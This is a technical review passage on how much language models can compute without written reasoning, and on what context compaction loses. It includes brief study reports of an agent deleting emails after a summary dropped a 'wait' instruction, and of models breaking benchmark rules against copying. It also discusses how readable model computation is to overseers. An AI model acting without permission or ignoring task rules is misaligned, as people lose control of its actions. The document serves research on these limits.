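Other designs would allow far longer unreadable computations. In a recurrent network, each token's computation starts from internal numbers left by the previous token, so a chain of steps can run along the text as well as up through the layers. With 100 layers and 100,000 tokens, the chain can be about 100,000 steps long instead of 100. If a model reasons by feeding its internal numbers back in, as COCONUT does, a thousand rounds make the chain a thousand times as long as in a single pass. A memory that stores such numbers between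 conversations removes the limit, because the stored numbers may result from any amount of earlier computation.

### Deciding what counts as readable

The result depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that partly to judgment. Sheffield and colleagues later proposed a stricter rule, under which a point in the computation is readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. The possible outputs at that point must still be limited to tokens that got their meaning from that training. The developer must not have retrained the model to treat those tokens as an encoding of some other kind of data.

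A developer can apply this rule before training begins, because it concerns only the design and the training plan. The disadvantage is that text still counts as readable even if later training happens to make it garbled.

For a standard network with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and *S* tokens of text, they put the depth at roughly

*L* × (4 log₂*d* + log₂*S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. The 80-layer example from earlier, with *d* = 8,192, has a depth of 80 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 7,120 for a million tokens and 6,320 for a thousand. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, while doubling *d* would add only 320.

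These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Sheffield and colleagues let a single operation do more. By their count, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B have a combined depth of at most 1,922, less than half the older bound for the whole model.

Depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and none that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Kimi K3 has more depth per layer than most because its linear layers pass a state from token to token. There is little public information about the depth of closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4.

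### Keeping a running total

Depth only limits what a network could do, so experiments are needed to find out what models actually do. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models a simple scorekeeping task. Three people started with between 5 and 20 points each, and a numbered list of updates followed (one person gains 4 points, another gives 2 away). The model then had to give one person's final score, replying with only the number in at most 16 tokens.

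Across all models, accuracy was 84.9% on problems with a single arithmetic step and 31.7% on problems with three, five or seven updates. It was 0.8% with 100 updates, and no model got more than 10% right with 50 or more. When the researchers told the models to write out their steps and allowed them 512 tokens, accuracy on the short problems rose to 88.0%.

Some of the low scores reflect the answer format. The table shows how many of the 60 short problems several models got right under different conditions. In the third column, the prompt still asked for the number alone, but the model was allowed a longer reply, and the last number in it counted as the answer.

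| Model | Number only, 16 tokens | Replies cut off at 16 tokens | Same prompt, 512 tokens | Told to write steps, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 0 | 51 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 0 | 39 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently started to write out its work despite the instruction, so its score of zero doesn't measure its arithmetic ability. But without the four models that account for most of the cut-off replies, accuracy on the short problems is still only 39%, compared with 85% with written steps. Format explains even fewer of the errors on the long problems. With 100 updates, 329 of the 360 replies contained exactly one number, as required, and 326 of those numbers were wrong. GPT-5.2, the best model on the short problems, solved 21 of 140 problems with 10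 to 100 updates.

The difficulty seems to come from how many items the model must combine at once, which is the limit the bandwidth model describes. In a variant where each update replaced a person's colour, location or status, only the last relevant update mattered, and accuracy was 90.0%. A shortage of layers is an unlikely cause, because the changes can be added to the starting score in any order, so even a hundred changes need only seven rounds of pairwise addition.

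Earlier tests borrowed from psychology had made models look more capable. Hou and colleagues note that models meet or exceed human norms on span tests, such as repeating a list of digits. Span and N-back tests are hard for people because the items are gone when they have to answer. A model still has the items in its context window and can look them up one at a time.

The updates in *WMIP* also stay in the context window, so the test provides little evidence about memory in the human sense. Unlike in span and N-back tests, however, no single item contains the answer.

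### Minutes of human work

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models on a wider range of tasks than scorekeeping. They gave 43 sets of test questions on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

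They also estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of that time, and used it to find the time at which the success rate is 50%. For GPT-5.5 this is about three minutes. The figure has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

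By comparison, an earlier study that let models write out their reasoning on software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

Many of the human times are uncertain. Some came from existing data, some from small trials, and the rest from estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. Some questions also test whether a model knows a fact, which requires little reasoning however long a person would need. But models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they have to answer immediately, so Ward and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound.

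As a check, they measured each question by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it, instead of by human time. By this measure, GPT-5.5 reaches about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days.

An average over so many subjects can hide large differences. A person with a pencil could probably work through fifty of the scorekeeping updates in a few minutes, but none of the models tested in *WMIP* could do so reliably. *WMIP* didn't test GPT-5.5.

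GPT-6 Astra seems to be beyond the range of the test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* had too few long tasks to measure the model's time horizon, so the analysis added imaginary sets of tasks, each taking a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The resulting estimate depends heavily on the number of imaginary tasks. But the same kind of test could still measure GPT-5.5's time horizon, at three minutes, so Astra's is probably much longer.

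### What filler tokens add

Models can reason somewhat further without written steps if they process meaningless filler text before answering. In *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) write that studies from 2023 and 2024 found filler useless or harmful unless developers had trained the model to use it. They train small models to use filler. The models first learn to predict the next written step of a solution after each block of filler. Later in training, they learn to predict only the final answer.

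Newer models benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, which reported Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 45% to 51%, found that the earliest model to show a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Dots and mock Latin worked about as well as counting. Among models that benefit, the gain is equivalent to handling tasks about 1.3 times as long (0.4 doublings), or about five months of progress at the rate Ward and colleagues measured.

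*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models on evaluating nested arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. The models did each task with and without filler that counted from 1 to 100.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
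|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The choice of model matters much more here than filler. GPT-5.5 solved almost everything without filler, while GPT-5.2 failed on most of the problems. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking models by these scores because they couldn't control how each company ran its model. Still, a difference this large suggests that results for 2025 models are already a poor guide to current ones.

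Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined how two open-weight models use filler internally. On small systems of equations, the filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. It helped only when it came between the question and the answer, where the network can use the question while processing the filler.

In one task, the model had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers translated the model's activations into tokens and saw the first number appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing.

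When the model solved the equations with filler, the intermediate results appeared in the same order across layers as when it answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before it wrote that result down. Filler therefore seems to give a single pass more positions to compute in without making it deeper. This fits the formulas above, in which extra tokens hardly change the depth.

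Extra computation doesn't explain every gain from filler. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, filler still helped Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, when they blocked the filler from drawing on the question at all.

### Fewer written steps in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, although complex tasks still appear to require written reasoning. Its announcement doesn't include the size of the reduction.

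A model that could derive five statements of the narrow argument in a single pass could write the argument in 60 lines instead of 300. A reader would then have to work out the four missing statements between each line and the next, or ask the model to fill them in. Statements added later work as well as ones written at the time for checking whether the conclusion follows, because a step's validity doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. They are less useful for learning how the model reached its answer, because they may differ from what the network computed at the time.

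## Written reasoning as working memory

A model that can't tell in one step whether a 2,000-line warehouse ledger has more ins than outs can find out by keeping a written count, adding 1 for each "in" and subtracting 1 for each "out". For a ledger that begins in, in, out, in, out, it writes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. Answering in one step would require using all 2,000 lines at once, but each step of the count uses only the previous number and one line of the ledger. At the end, the model only needs to check whether the last number is positive.

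Tomlinson and colleagues worked out a version of this count for the bandwidth model. Their version has a bandwidth of (0, 2), meaning that it needs no summary and fetches two tokens at each step. It can write only binary digits, so each count takes about log₂ *n* tokens. For 2,000 lines, that is 11 tokens per count and about 22,000 in all. Real models have single tokens for many whole numbers, which removes most of the log₂ *n* factor.

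The three-number problem is to decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to zero with the last one. It also breaks up into small steps. If the last number is −11 and the list contains a 7, the missing partner is 4, and it is easy to search the list for a 4. The model writes one token for the missing partner and one for the search result, so about two tokens per number are enough.

Checking reachability takes more bookkeeping. Suppose a text contains six implications in this order: C → D, A → B, E → F, B → E, A → C, D → B. To find out whether F follows from A, a model can write out the steps of a search.

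| Line | Statement explored | Leads to | Still to explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C | B, C |
| 2 | B | E | C, E |
| 3 | C | D | E, D |
| 4 | E | F | none needed, F found |

The implications are scattered through the text, but at every line the written list determines which ones to look up next.

In a large network the list can grow long, and a single line of the search would then depend on too many items at once. Tomlinson and colleagues avoid this by writing a new status for every point in every round, using one token per point. Each token depends on at most three others, but a network of *n* points can take about *n*² tokens, or roughly 10,000 for 101 points.

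### Any problem, given enough tokens

Schnabel and colleagues proved that a bandwidth of (2, 3), meaning a two-bit summary and three tokens of attention, is enough to solve any decidable problem if the model can write as many intermediate tokens as it needs. A decidable problem is a yes-or-no problem for which some program always finishes with the right answer.

The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Any program can run on such a machine. The model simulates it by writing out the whole tape and the machine's current state after every step. Only the cell under the head can change in a step, so nearly every symbol is copied from the same place in the previous version. Each token therefore depends on only a few earlier ones, however long the tape is.

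This copying makes the method impractical. A computation of a million steps on a tape of a thousand cells, which a laptop does in about a millisecond, would take about a billion tokens. At $40 per million tokens, the price of output from Claude Fable 5.2, that would cost about $40,000.

Some methods use fewer tokens, but some problems need very long chains of reasoning whatever the method. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that running a language model takes time proportional to roughly *n*² for each token, so if a short chain solved a problem, running the model would be a fast algorithm for it. Deciding in general whether a timetable can meet a set of constraints is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input's length. If they are right, the number of reasoning tokens needed for this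 problem can't grow that slowly either.

### What a hard question costs

Tomlinson and colleagues also proved that much simpler problems require a minimum number of reasoning tokens, however the model reasons. With any constant bandwidth, this minimum is at least proportional to the length of the list for majority and the three-number problem, and to the number of links for reachability.

The proof extends the decoy argument that showed reachability to be hard in one step. Attention fetches up to *b* tokens for each token of reasoning, so a longer chain needs more decoys to keep attention away from anything informative. If the chain is short compared with the list, the list has room for enough decoys. The model then writes exactly the same reasoning for two lists with opposite answers, so it must be wrong about one of them.

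The theorem describes how the minimum amount of reasoning grows with the length of the input, but the amounts it guarantees are very small. For majority with a bandwidth of (2, 3), the proof guarantees only about one token of reasoning for every 192 entries, which is less than one token for a list of 101.

Some hard problems require far fewer written tokens. In pointer chasing, each entry of a list gives the position of another entry, and the task is to follow these pointers for a given number of jumps. If the number of jumps grows with the length of the list, no model with constant bandwidth can do this in one step. But a model that writes down each position needs only one token per jump. Ten jumps through a list of a million entries take ten tokens, because the answer depends on only ten entries.

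In tests with lists and networks of up to 101 items, the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem on all three hard tasks. On easy problems, such as comparing two lists, its reasoning stopped getting longer as the input grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote far more, between 8,000 and 9,000 tokens for a list of 101 items in the majority and three-number problems, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%.

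Tomlinson and colleagues then turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. With 50 or 100 words, accuracy on reachability and the three-number problem improved but still fell as the problems grew. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect, even on the largest problems. GPT-5.2 had evidently been using many more tokens than it needed when it reasoned on its own, but any fixed limit will eventually be too small for these problems as they grow.

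GPT-5.2 did badly on Majority for a different reason. When told to count the ones step by step, it often refused to show the count or jumped straight to a wrong total. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained or instructed it not to reveal its reasoning. With internal reasoning on, the same model solved nearly all of these problems, so it must have had some reliable way of counting.

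With full attention, each new token also takes more computation as the chain grows. If the prompt and the chain both have *n* tokens, the earlier formulas give 2*n*²*d* attention operations per layer for reading the prompt and another 6*n*²*d* for writing the chain, four times as many in total as for reading alone. If the chain is ten times as long as the prompt, the total is 121 times as many. In either case, doubling the size of the problem quadruples the attention computation, which is why Tomlinson and colleagues describe the total computation as at least quadratic.

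A model can reach its output limit before cost becomes a problem. A list of 500,000 one-token entries leaves room in a million-token context window for the model to write one token per entry as it counts. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can write only 128,000 tokens in one answer, so they would have to count about four entries per token or spread the work over several answers.

### Does the content of the reasoning matter?

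If written reasoning works as memory, a model should fail when that reasoning is erased. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task* with a problem about rearranging five objects. The input is a sequence of rearrangements, each chosen from a set of 60, and the task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying them all in order. This is easy in the bandwidth model because 6 bits can hold the result so far. But each result depends on the previous one, so a long sequence needs more depth than a single pass has. He and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption about circuits, that a model can do no better than guess on long sequences when filler replaces its reasoning.

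Small networks trained to write down the result after each rearrangement solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written results, accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained to write fewer than one result per rearrangement failed. Writing can therefore make up for a lack of depth as well as a lack of bandwidth.

He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from making models answer immediately when they were trained to reason first. Shuffling the sentences of the finished reasoning did not reduce accuracy, while shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the reasoning did. Sentence order can still matter while the model is writing, but the model can read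 the answer from finished reasoning with its sentences in any order.

### The window as a computer's memory

The proof by Schnabel and colleagues assumes that the model can look back over everything it has written. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, considered a network that can write without limit but works only from a window of its most recent tokens. They proved that networks of fixed size with a window proportional to *s* can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to *s*, provided that *s* is at least the length of the input.

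One half of the proof shows that a window of *s* tokens can't do more than a memory of size proportional to *s*. A computer can run the network by storing the last *s* tokens and deleting the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Since the network has a fixed size, computing the next token also takes working memory proportional to *s*.

For the other half, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue. New tokens join at the back, and the oldest drops out at the front. Suppose a machine's tape contains A B C D and the machine is reading A. To replace A with X and move right, the network writes X. A drops out, leaving B C D X, with B at the front. To move left again, the network copies B, C and D to the back, which brings X to the front and leaves X B C D. The network keeps any token it still needs by writing it again before it drops out.

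Moving left takes three tokens on a tape of four cells and 999 on a tape of a thousand. A computation of *t* steps in memory of size *s* can therefore take a number of tokens proportional to *t* × *s*, which is as bad as copying out the whole tape at every step.

In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang reduced the number of tokens to *t* × *s*^*c*, where *c* can be made arbitrarily small by adding attention heads and layers. The network keeps several queues of increasing length instead of one long queue. The symbols near the machine's head are in the shortest queue, which takes little time to go round, and the network rarely has to use the long queues. For a machine with two tapes, *c* is 12 / (heads per layer × layers). A network with 64 heads in each of 80 layers has a *c* of about 0.002, so for a memory of a million symbols, *s*^*c* is about 1.03. The number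 of tokens is then roughly proportional to the number of steps, though the proof doesn't specify the constant factor.

Because each token in this construction attends only to tokens at a few fixed distances back, the computation per token doesn't grow with the window. The quadratic growth in computation described above therefore comes from full attention, not from written reasoning in general.

Earlier proofs that language models can carry out any computation mostly needed a context window long enough to hold the input and the entire history of the computation. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction that uses about one token per step, but the network's number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Li and Wang's equivalence shows that the window needs to grow only with the memory a problem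 requires, which can be much smaller than the number of steps. For example, solving a Sokoban puzzle, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, can take an enormous number of moves, but a program needs to store little more than the current position.

Li and Wang also cite Williams's 2025 theorem that any computation of *t* steps can run in memory proportional to the square root of *t* log *t*. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps needs memory for only about 6 million symbols, though running it in so little memory may take far longer.

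A million tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 contain about 2 megabytes of information, roughly the memory of a personal computer from 1990. The equivalence holds only up to a constant factor. Computers of that kind ran serious software, but they executed each step almost without error, which language models don't.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) proves that looping *L* times can reduce both the window and the number of written tokens by a factor of *L*. The network still needs the same total memory, but it stores more of it in the cache, as separate results for each round of the loop. The proof assumes that the cache already contains the right starting values. It also shows that a short written record can come from a long computation, since a reader would see only every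 *L*th step.

In all of these theorems, "can" means that suitable weights exist. Li and Wang choose the weights by hand for a particular machine, and the tokens are symbols on a tape, not words. One such network can run any program included in its prompt, but its position encoding must still be set for the length of the window. These theorems don't show that training on ordinary text would produce such weights. Zhou and Lu suspect that learning them would be especially hard for looped networks, because the training text contains no examples of the steps between written tokens.

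### Proofs on a small blackboard

Proof complexity also studies how much memory a task needs, where the memory is the blackboard on which the proof is written. In resolution, each line is a clause, which states that at least one of several things is true. The resolution rule derives "*B* or *C*" from "*B* or *x*" and "*C* or not *x*". A proof starts with clauses that can't all be true and ends with a contradiction.

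Nordström uses an example with six variables. The premises are that *u*, *v* and *w* are true, that *u* and *v* imply *x*, that *v* and *w* imply *y*, that *x* and *y* imply *z*, and that *z* is false. Someone who works forwards derives *x*, keeps it on the board and then derives *y*, which needs room for four clauses. Working backwards from *z* needs room for only three.

| Line | Clause | Follows from |
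|---|---|---|
| 1 | not *z* | premise |
| 2 | not *x*, or not *y*, or *z* | premise |
| 3 | not *x*, or not *y* | 1, 2 |
| 4 | not *v*, or not *w*, or *y* | premise |
| 5 | not *x*, or not *v*, or not *w* | 3, 4 |
| 6 | not *u*, or not *v*, or *x* | premise |
| 7 | not *u*, or not *v*, or not *w* | 5, 6 |
| 8 | *u* | premise |
| 9 | not *v*, or not *w* | 7, 8 |
| 10 | *v* | premise |
| 11 | not *w* | 9, 10 |
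| 12 | *w* | premise |
| 13 | contradiction | 11, 12 |

After each derivation, we can erase the two clauses it used. The board needs room for at least three clauses, the two used in a derivation and the one they produce.

The backward proof needs fewer lines on the board partly because its lines are longer. Line 7 mentions three variables, and in a larger example a single line could mention thousands. Ben-Sasson and Nordström (2010), in *Understanding Space in Proof Complexity*, prevent long lines from saving space on the board by replacing each variable with the statement that exactly one of two new variables is true. Written out in clauses, a line with *k* variables becomes 2^*k* lines, so line 7 becomes eight. Any proof that had to mention many variables at once now has to keep many lines on the board.

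They used this method to construct formulas that have short proofs and proofs that need little memory, but no short proofs that need little memory. In the table, *n* is the size of the formula, a short proof has a length proportional to *n*, and constant factors are left out.

| Smallest board known to be enough | Board for a short proof | Length with a smaller board |
|---|---|---|
| constant | √*n* | at least (*n*/*s*)² for a board of *s* lines |
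| (log *n*)² | *n*/log *n* | more than any fixed power of *n* |
| *n*/log *n* | *n* | exponential in a power of *n*, for any board up to a large multiple of *n*/log *n* |

In the first row, halving the board makes the proof four times as long. For a formula of size one million, a board of 1,000 lines allows a proof of about a million lines, while a board of ten lines requires a proof of about ten billion lines.

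The last row is much more severe. With room for the whole formula, someone who could see every consequence of what was on the board would need only *n* + 1 lines to write down all the premises and conclude that they contradict each other. If the board is smaller by a factor of about log *n*, the same person needs exponentially many lines. Ben-Sasson and Nordström proved this for rules that can derive anything the board implies, provided each line is still a clause. Better reasoning at each step therefore can't make up for the missing memory.

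A richer language can sometimes reduce the number of lines the board must hold. Ben-Sasson and Nordström also constructed formulas that need a board of at least about √(*n*/log *n*) lines in resolution, which is about 220 lines for a formula of size one million. The same formulas need only a constant number of lines if a line can also contain alternatives such as "*a* and *b*, or *c* and *d*". Similarly, a good definition in ordinary mathematics may let one line express what would otherwise take many.

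Proof length can trade off against depth as well as memory. *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) includes formulas for which any short proof has to be extremely deep. Researchers designed all of these formulas to show such effects, and nobody knows how often ordinary arguments behave like them.

A small working memory can make an argument longer without making it impossible. The final step of the wide argument uses forty constraints at once to show that no timetable can meet them all. A different proof goes through every possible timetable in turn and, for each, names a constraint that it breaks. This requires holding only the current timetable and one constraint in memory at a time, and each line is easy to check. But with twenty lessons and ten possible times for each, there are 10²⁰ timetables, so writing out the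 proof at a thousand timetables a second would take about 3 billion years.

Practical programs for such problems, called SAT solvers, work between these extremes. When a partial solution fails, the program derives a clause that explains the failure and stores it, which can rule out a vast number of other attempts. According to Nordström, memory then becomes a main bottleneck, because the program can't store every clause it derives and has to choose which to keep.

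## What happens when the window is full

When its context window is full, a language model has to discard something before it can continue, with no reliable way to predict what it will need later. A SAT solver with too many stored clauses has the same problem.

Suppose step 50 of a 300-step argument shows that a number *x* is not zero. The window fills at step 200, and step 250 divides by *x*. Whether the model can still justify that division depends on how the system made room.

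| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | How the loss shows at step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The latest text, word for word | Everything older | The model divides without a reason, or derives the condition again |
| Compaction | A summary of the whole argument | Whatever the summary omits or distorts | The summary looks complete, so nothing signals a gap |
| Deleting spent reasoning | Results and unfinished work, word for word | Working that seemed finished | The condition is missing if it appeared only in the deleted working |
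| Notes | Whatever the model wrote down | Whatever it didn't | A note from step 50 is intact, but without one the condition is gone |
| Search over a stored record | Everything, outside the window | Nothing, as long as the model searches | The model can find step 50, but may not look for it |

The sliding window here removes text from the input, whereas sliding-window attention limits how far a layer can attend. Many systems combine several of these methods.

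Losing the condition doesn't always make the argument wrong. If *x* isn't zero, the division is valid even if the model can't justify it. But if step 50 had covered only one of two cases, a model that had lost that step would also divide by *x* in the other case, where *x* might be zero.

### What summaries leave out

Compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and what it keeps varies from run to run.

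Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compressing an agent's history disrupts its work in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from each summary and was allowed no more actions than the successful run had needed from that point.

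The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, at 68.5%, and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, at 46.0%. Some of the failures may be due to the limit on actions, because even an agent with its full history could have taken longer than the original run.

In web research, success fell from 52.9% when the interruption came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A programming agent stores most of its progress in files, which compaction doesn't change. When interrupted three quarters of the way through and left with only the files, without history or a summary, an agent still finished 71.9% of the programming tasks, compared with 15.6% when Chen and colleagues also reset the files. The findings of a web search are mostly in the window, and so are the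 steps of an argument unless the model saves them somewhere.

Among the failed runs, agents were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when the summary left out something critical. In the example, the model would prove again that *x* is not zero, which wastes tokens but does no other harm.

Other summaries recorded guesses as facts. This error was more common in runs that ended early with a failure (56.7%) than in runs that used up their actions (46.0%). *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent can't tell a plan from an established fact once both are lines in a summary. It surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that most ask for decisions and next steps, which puts plans into the summary by design. In the same way, a summary could record "assume for now that *x* is not zero" as "*x* is not zero". *Beyond Compaction*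 (2026) adds that nobody can detect such errors from the summary alone.

### Side conditions go first

Summaries are especially likely to lose statements like "*x* is not zero", because the argument can go on for 200 steps without using them. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar loss of instructions given to agents. They asked an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message that only told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

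In a larger set of tests, an average of 17% of such instructions survived compaction. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material. In one collection of agent records, about 90% of the instructions survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer did at 100,000, although the summaries were about the same length in both cases.

Wang and colleagues then added a component that stores the instructions separately and attaches them to each summary. Retention rose above 90%, so lack of space was not why the instructions had gone missing.

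Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on projects that take hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.4 didn't get worse even after 16 or more compactions. Early compaction did hurt the older GPT-5.3-Codex, lowering its score from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers.

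But the summaries lost rules that hardly affected the scores. In ProgramBench, the test of rebuilding a program without its code, the prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the compaction prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each new summary builds on the last, so a dropped rule doesn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries were missing 0.51 rules on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex's were missing 2.73. Models that broke the rules had started doing so before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

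Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

### Summarising before the question is known

A summary has to be written before anyone knows what it will be used for. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe the summary as a one-way message of limited length, written by a sender who has the full history, to a receiver who must answer a question from that message alone. They proved that the smallest summary sufficient for a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest such message. Computer scientists call that length one-way communication complexity and have studied it for decades, so their results apply directly to compaction.

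The questions people might ask therefore determine how short a summary can be. The warehouse ledger's two totals are enough to answer the majority question, but if someone might ask about any one of the 2,000 lines, the summary has to encode them all. Writing new text can also be better than keeping selected passages, since no one can work out the ledger's totals from a small selection of its lines. For one family of questions, Tirmazi and colleagues proved that selection needs more space by a factor that grows with log *n*.

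They also tested the compaction service that Anthropic offers to developers. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that every question would ask whether a particular item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were about as accurate as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that stores a compact code for a list, made far fewer errors using the same amount of space. A control experiment confirmed that the errors came from the compaction. However, ordinary prose is a poor format for 15,000 unrelated items, and most arguments have more structure that a summary can use.

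An agent could keep the full history and write a new summary for every question, which would avoid deciding in advance what to keep. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most agents therefore summarise once, continue from the result, and later summarise the summary.

### What a fixed model can compute

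Li and Wang's equivalence between window and memory, described in the previous section, applies to a family of networks in which more demanding tasks get larger windows. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, considers a single network with a fixed window of *N* tokens and fixed numerical precision. It shows that what this network can compute on inputs of any length depends on what the surrounding system does with text that doesn't fit in the window.

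With summaries alone, the system is no more powerful than a computer whose memory stays the same size however long the input is.

An appending system works like Li and Wang's queue, except that the queue can be longer than the window. At each step, the model reads the first *N* tokens of the queue and writes one new token at the end. The system then removes the first token. Even with a window of two tokens, an appending system can have exactly the power of a computer whose memory is proportional to the length of the input.

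A fixed model can match a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory if it has a store that it can read from and write to. Cui and colleagues take this result from Schuurmans, who supported it with experiments on a real language model but didn't prove how a network would carry out each operation.

The proof for summaries covers a system that reads its input from left to right and replaces the contents of its window with a summary whenever the window fills up. It shows that a computer can imitate this system with a constant amount of memory. The system's next step depends only on the tokens in the window and the input it hasn't read yet, so the computer needs to store only a copy of the window and the working for one pass through the network. The computer adds each new token to its copy as the system does, and when the system summarises, it works out the same summary and replaces its copy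 with it. It never needs to go back to earlier input. The memory needed is constant because neither the window nor the working for one pass grows with the input.

A computer with constant memory has a limited number of possible states, which rules out some tasks that seem simple, such as checking whether two texts of any length are identical. The earlier counting argument about linear attention applies too, because a window of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* has only *V*^*N* possible contents. If the first text can be longer than the window, two different versions of it must sometimes leave the same contents in the window, and the system then can't tell which version matches the second text.

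For a vocabulary of 160,000 and a window of a million tokens, the number of possible contents has about 5.2 million digits. The counting argument here guarantees an error only when the texts are longer than about a million tokens and can be any sequence of tokens. The theorem doesn't show that any practical task must fail at the lengths people use. A laptop also has fixed memory, so by the same reasoning some inputs are too long for it to compare.

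The theorem therefore does little to explain the missing condition at step 250, because "*x* is not zero" is short enough that the model could have included it in any summary. The result for a readable and writable store also doesn't guarantee that a model will save the right line or look it up in time.

### Training models to discard text

A model might learn from experience what to keep, but the final reward for a long task depends on many actions and often on several summaries, so it provides little information about any one of them (*RECAP*, 2026). Several methods have nevertheless trained models to work with a small window.

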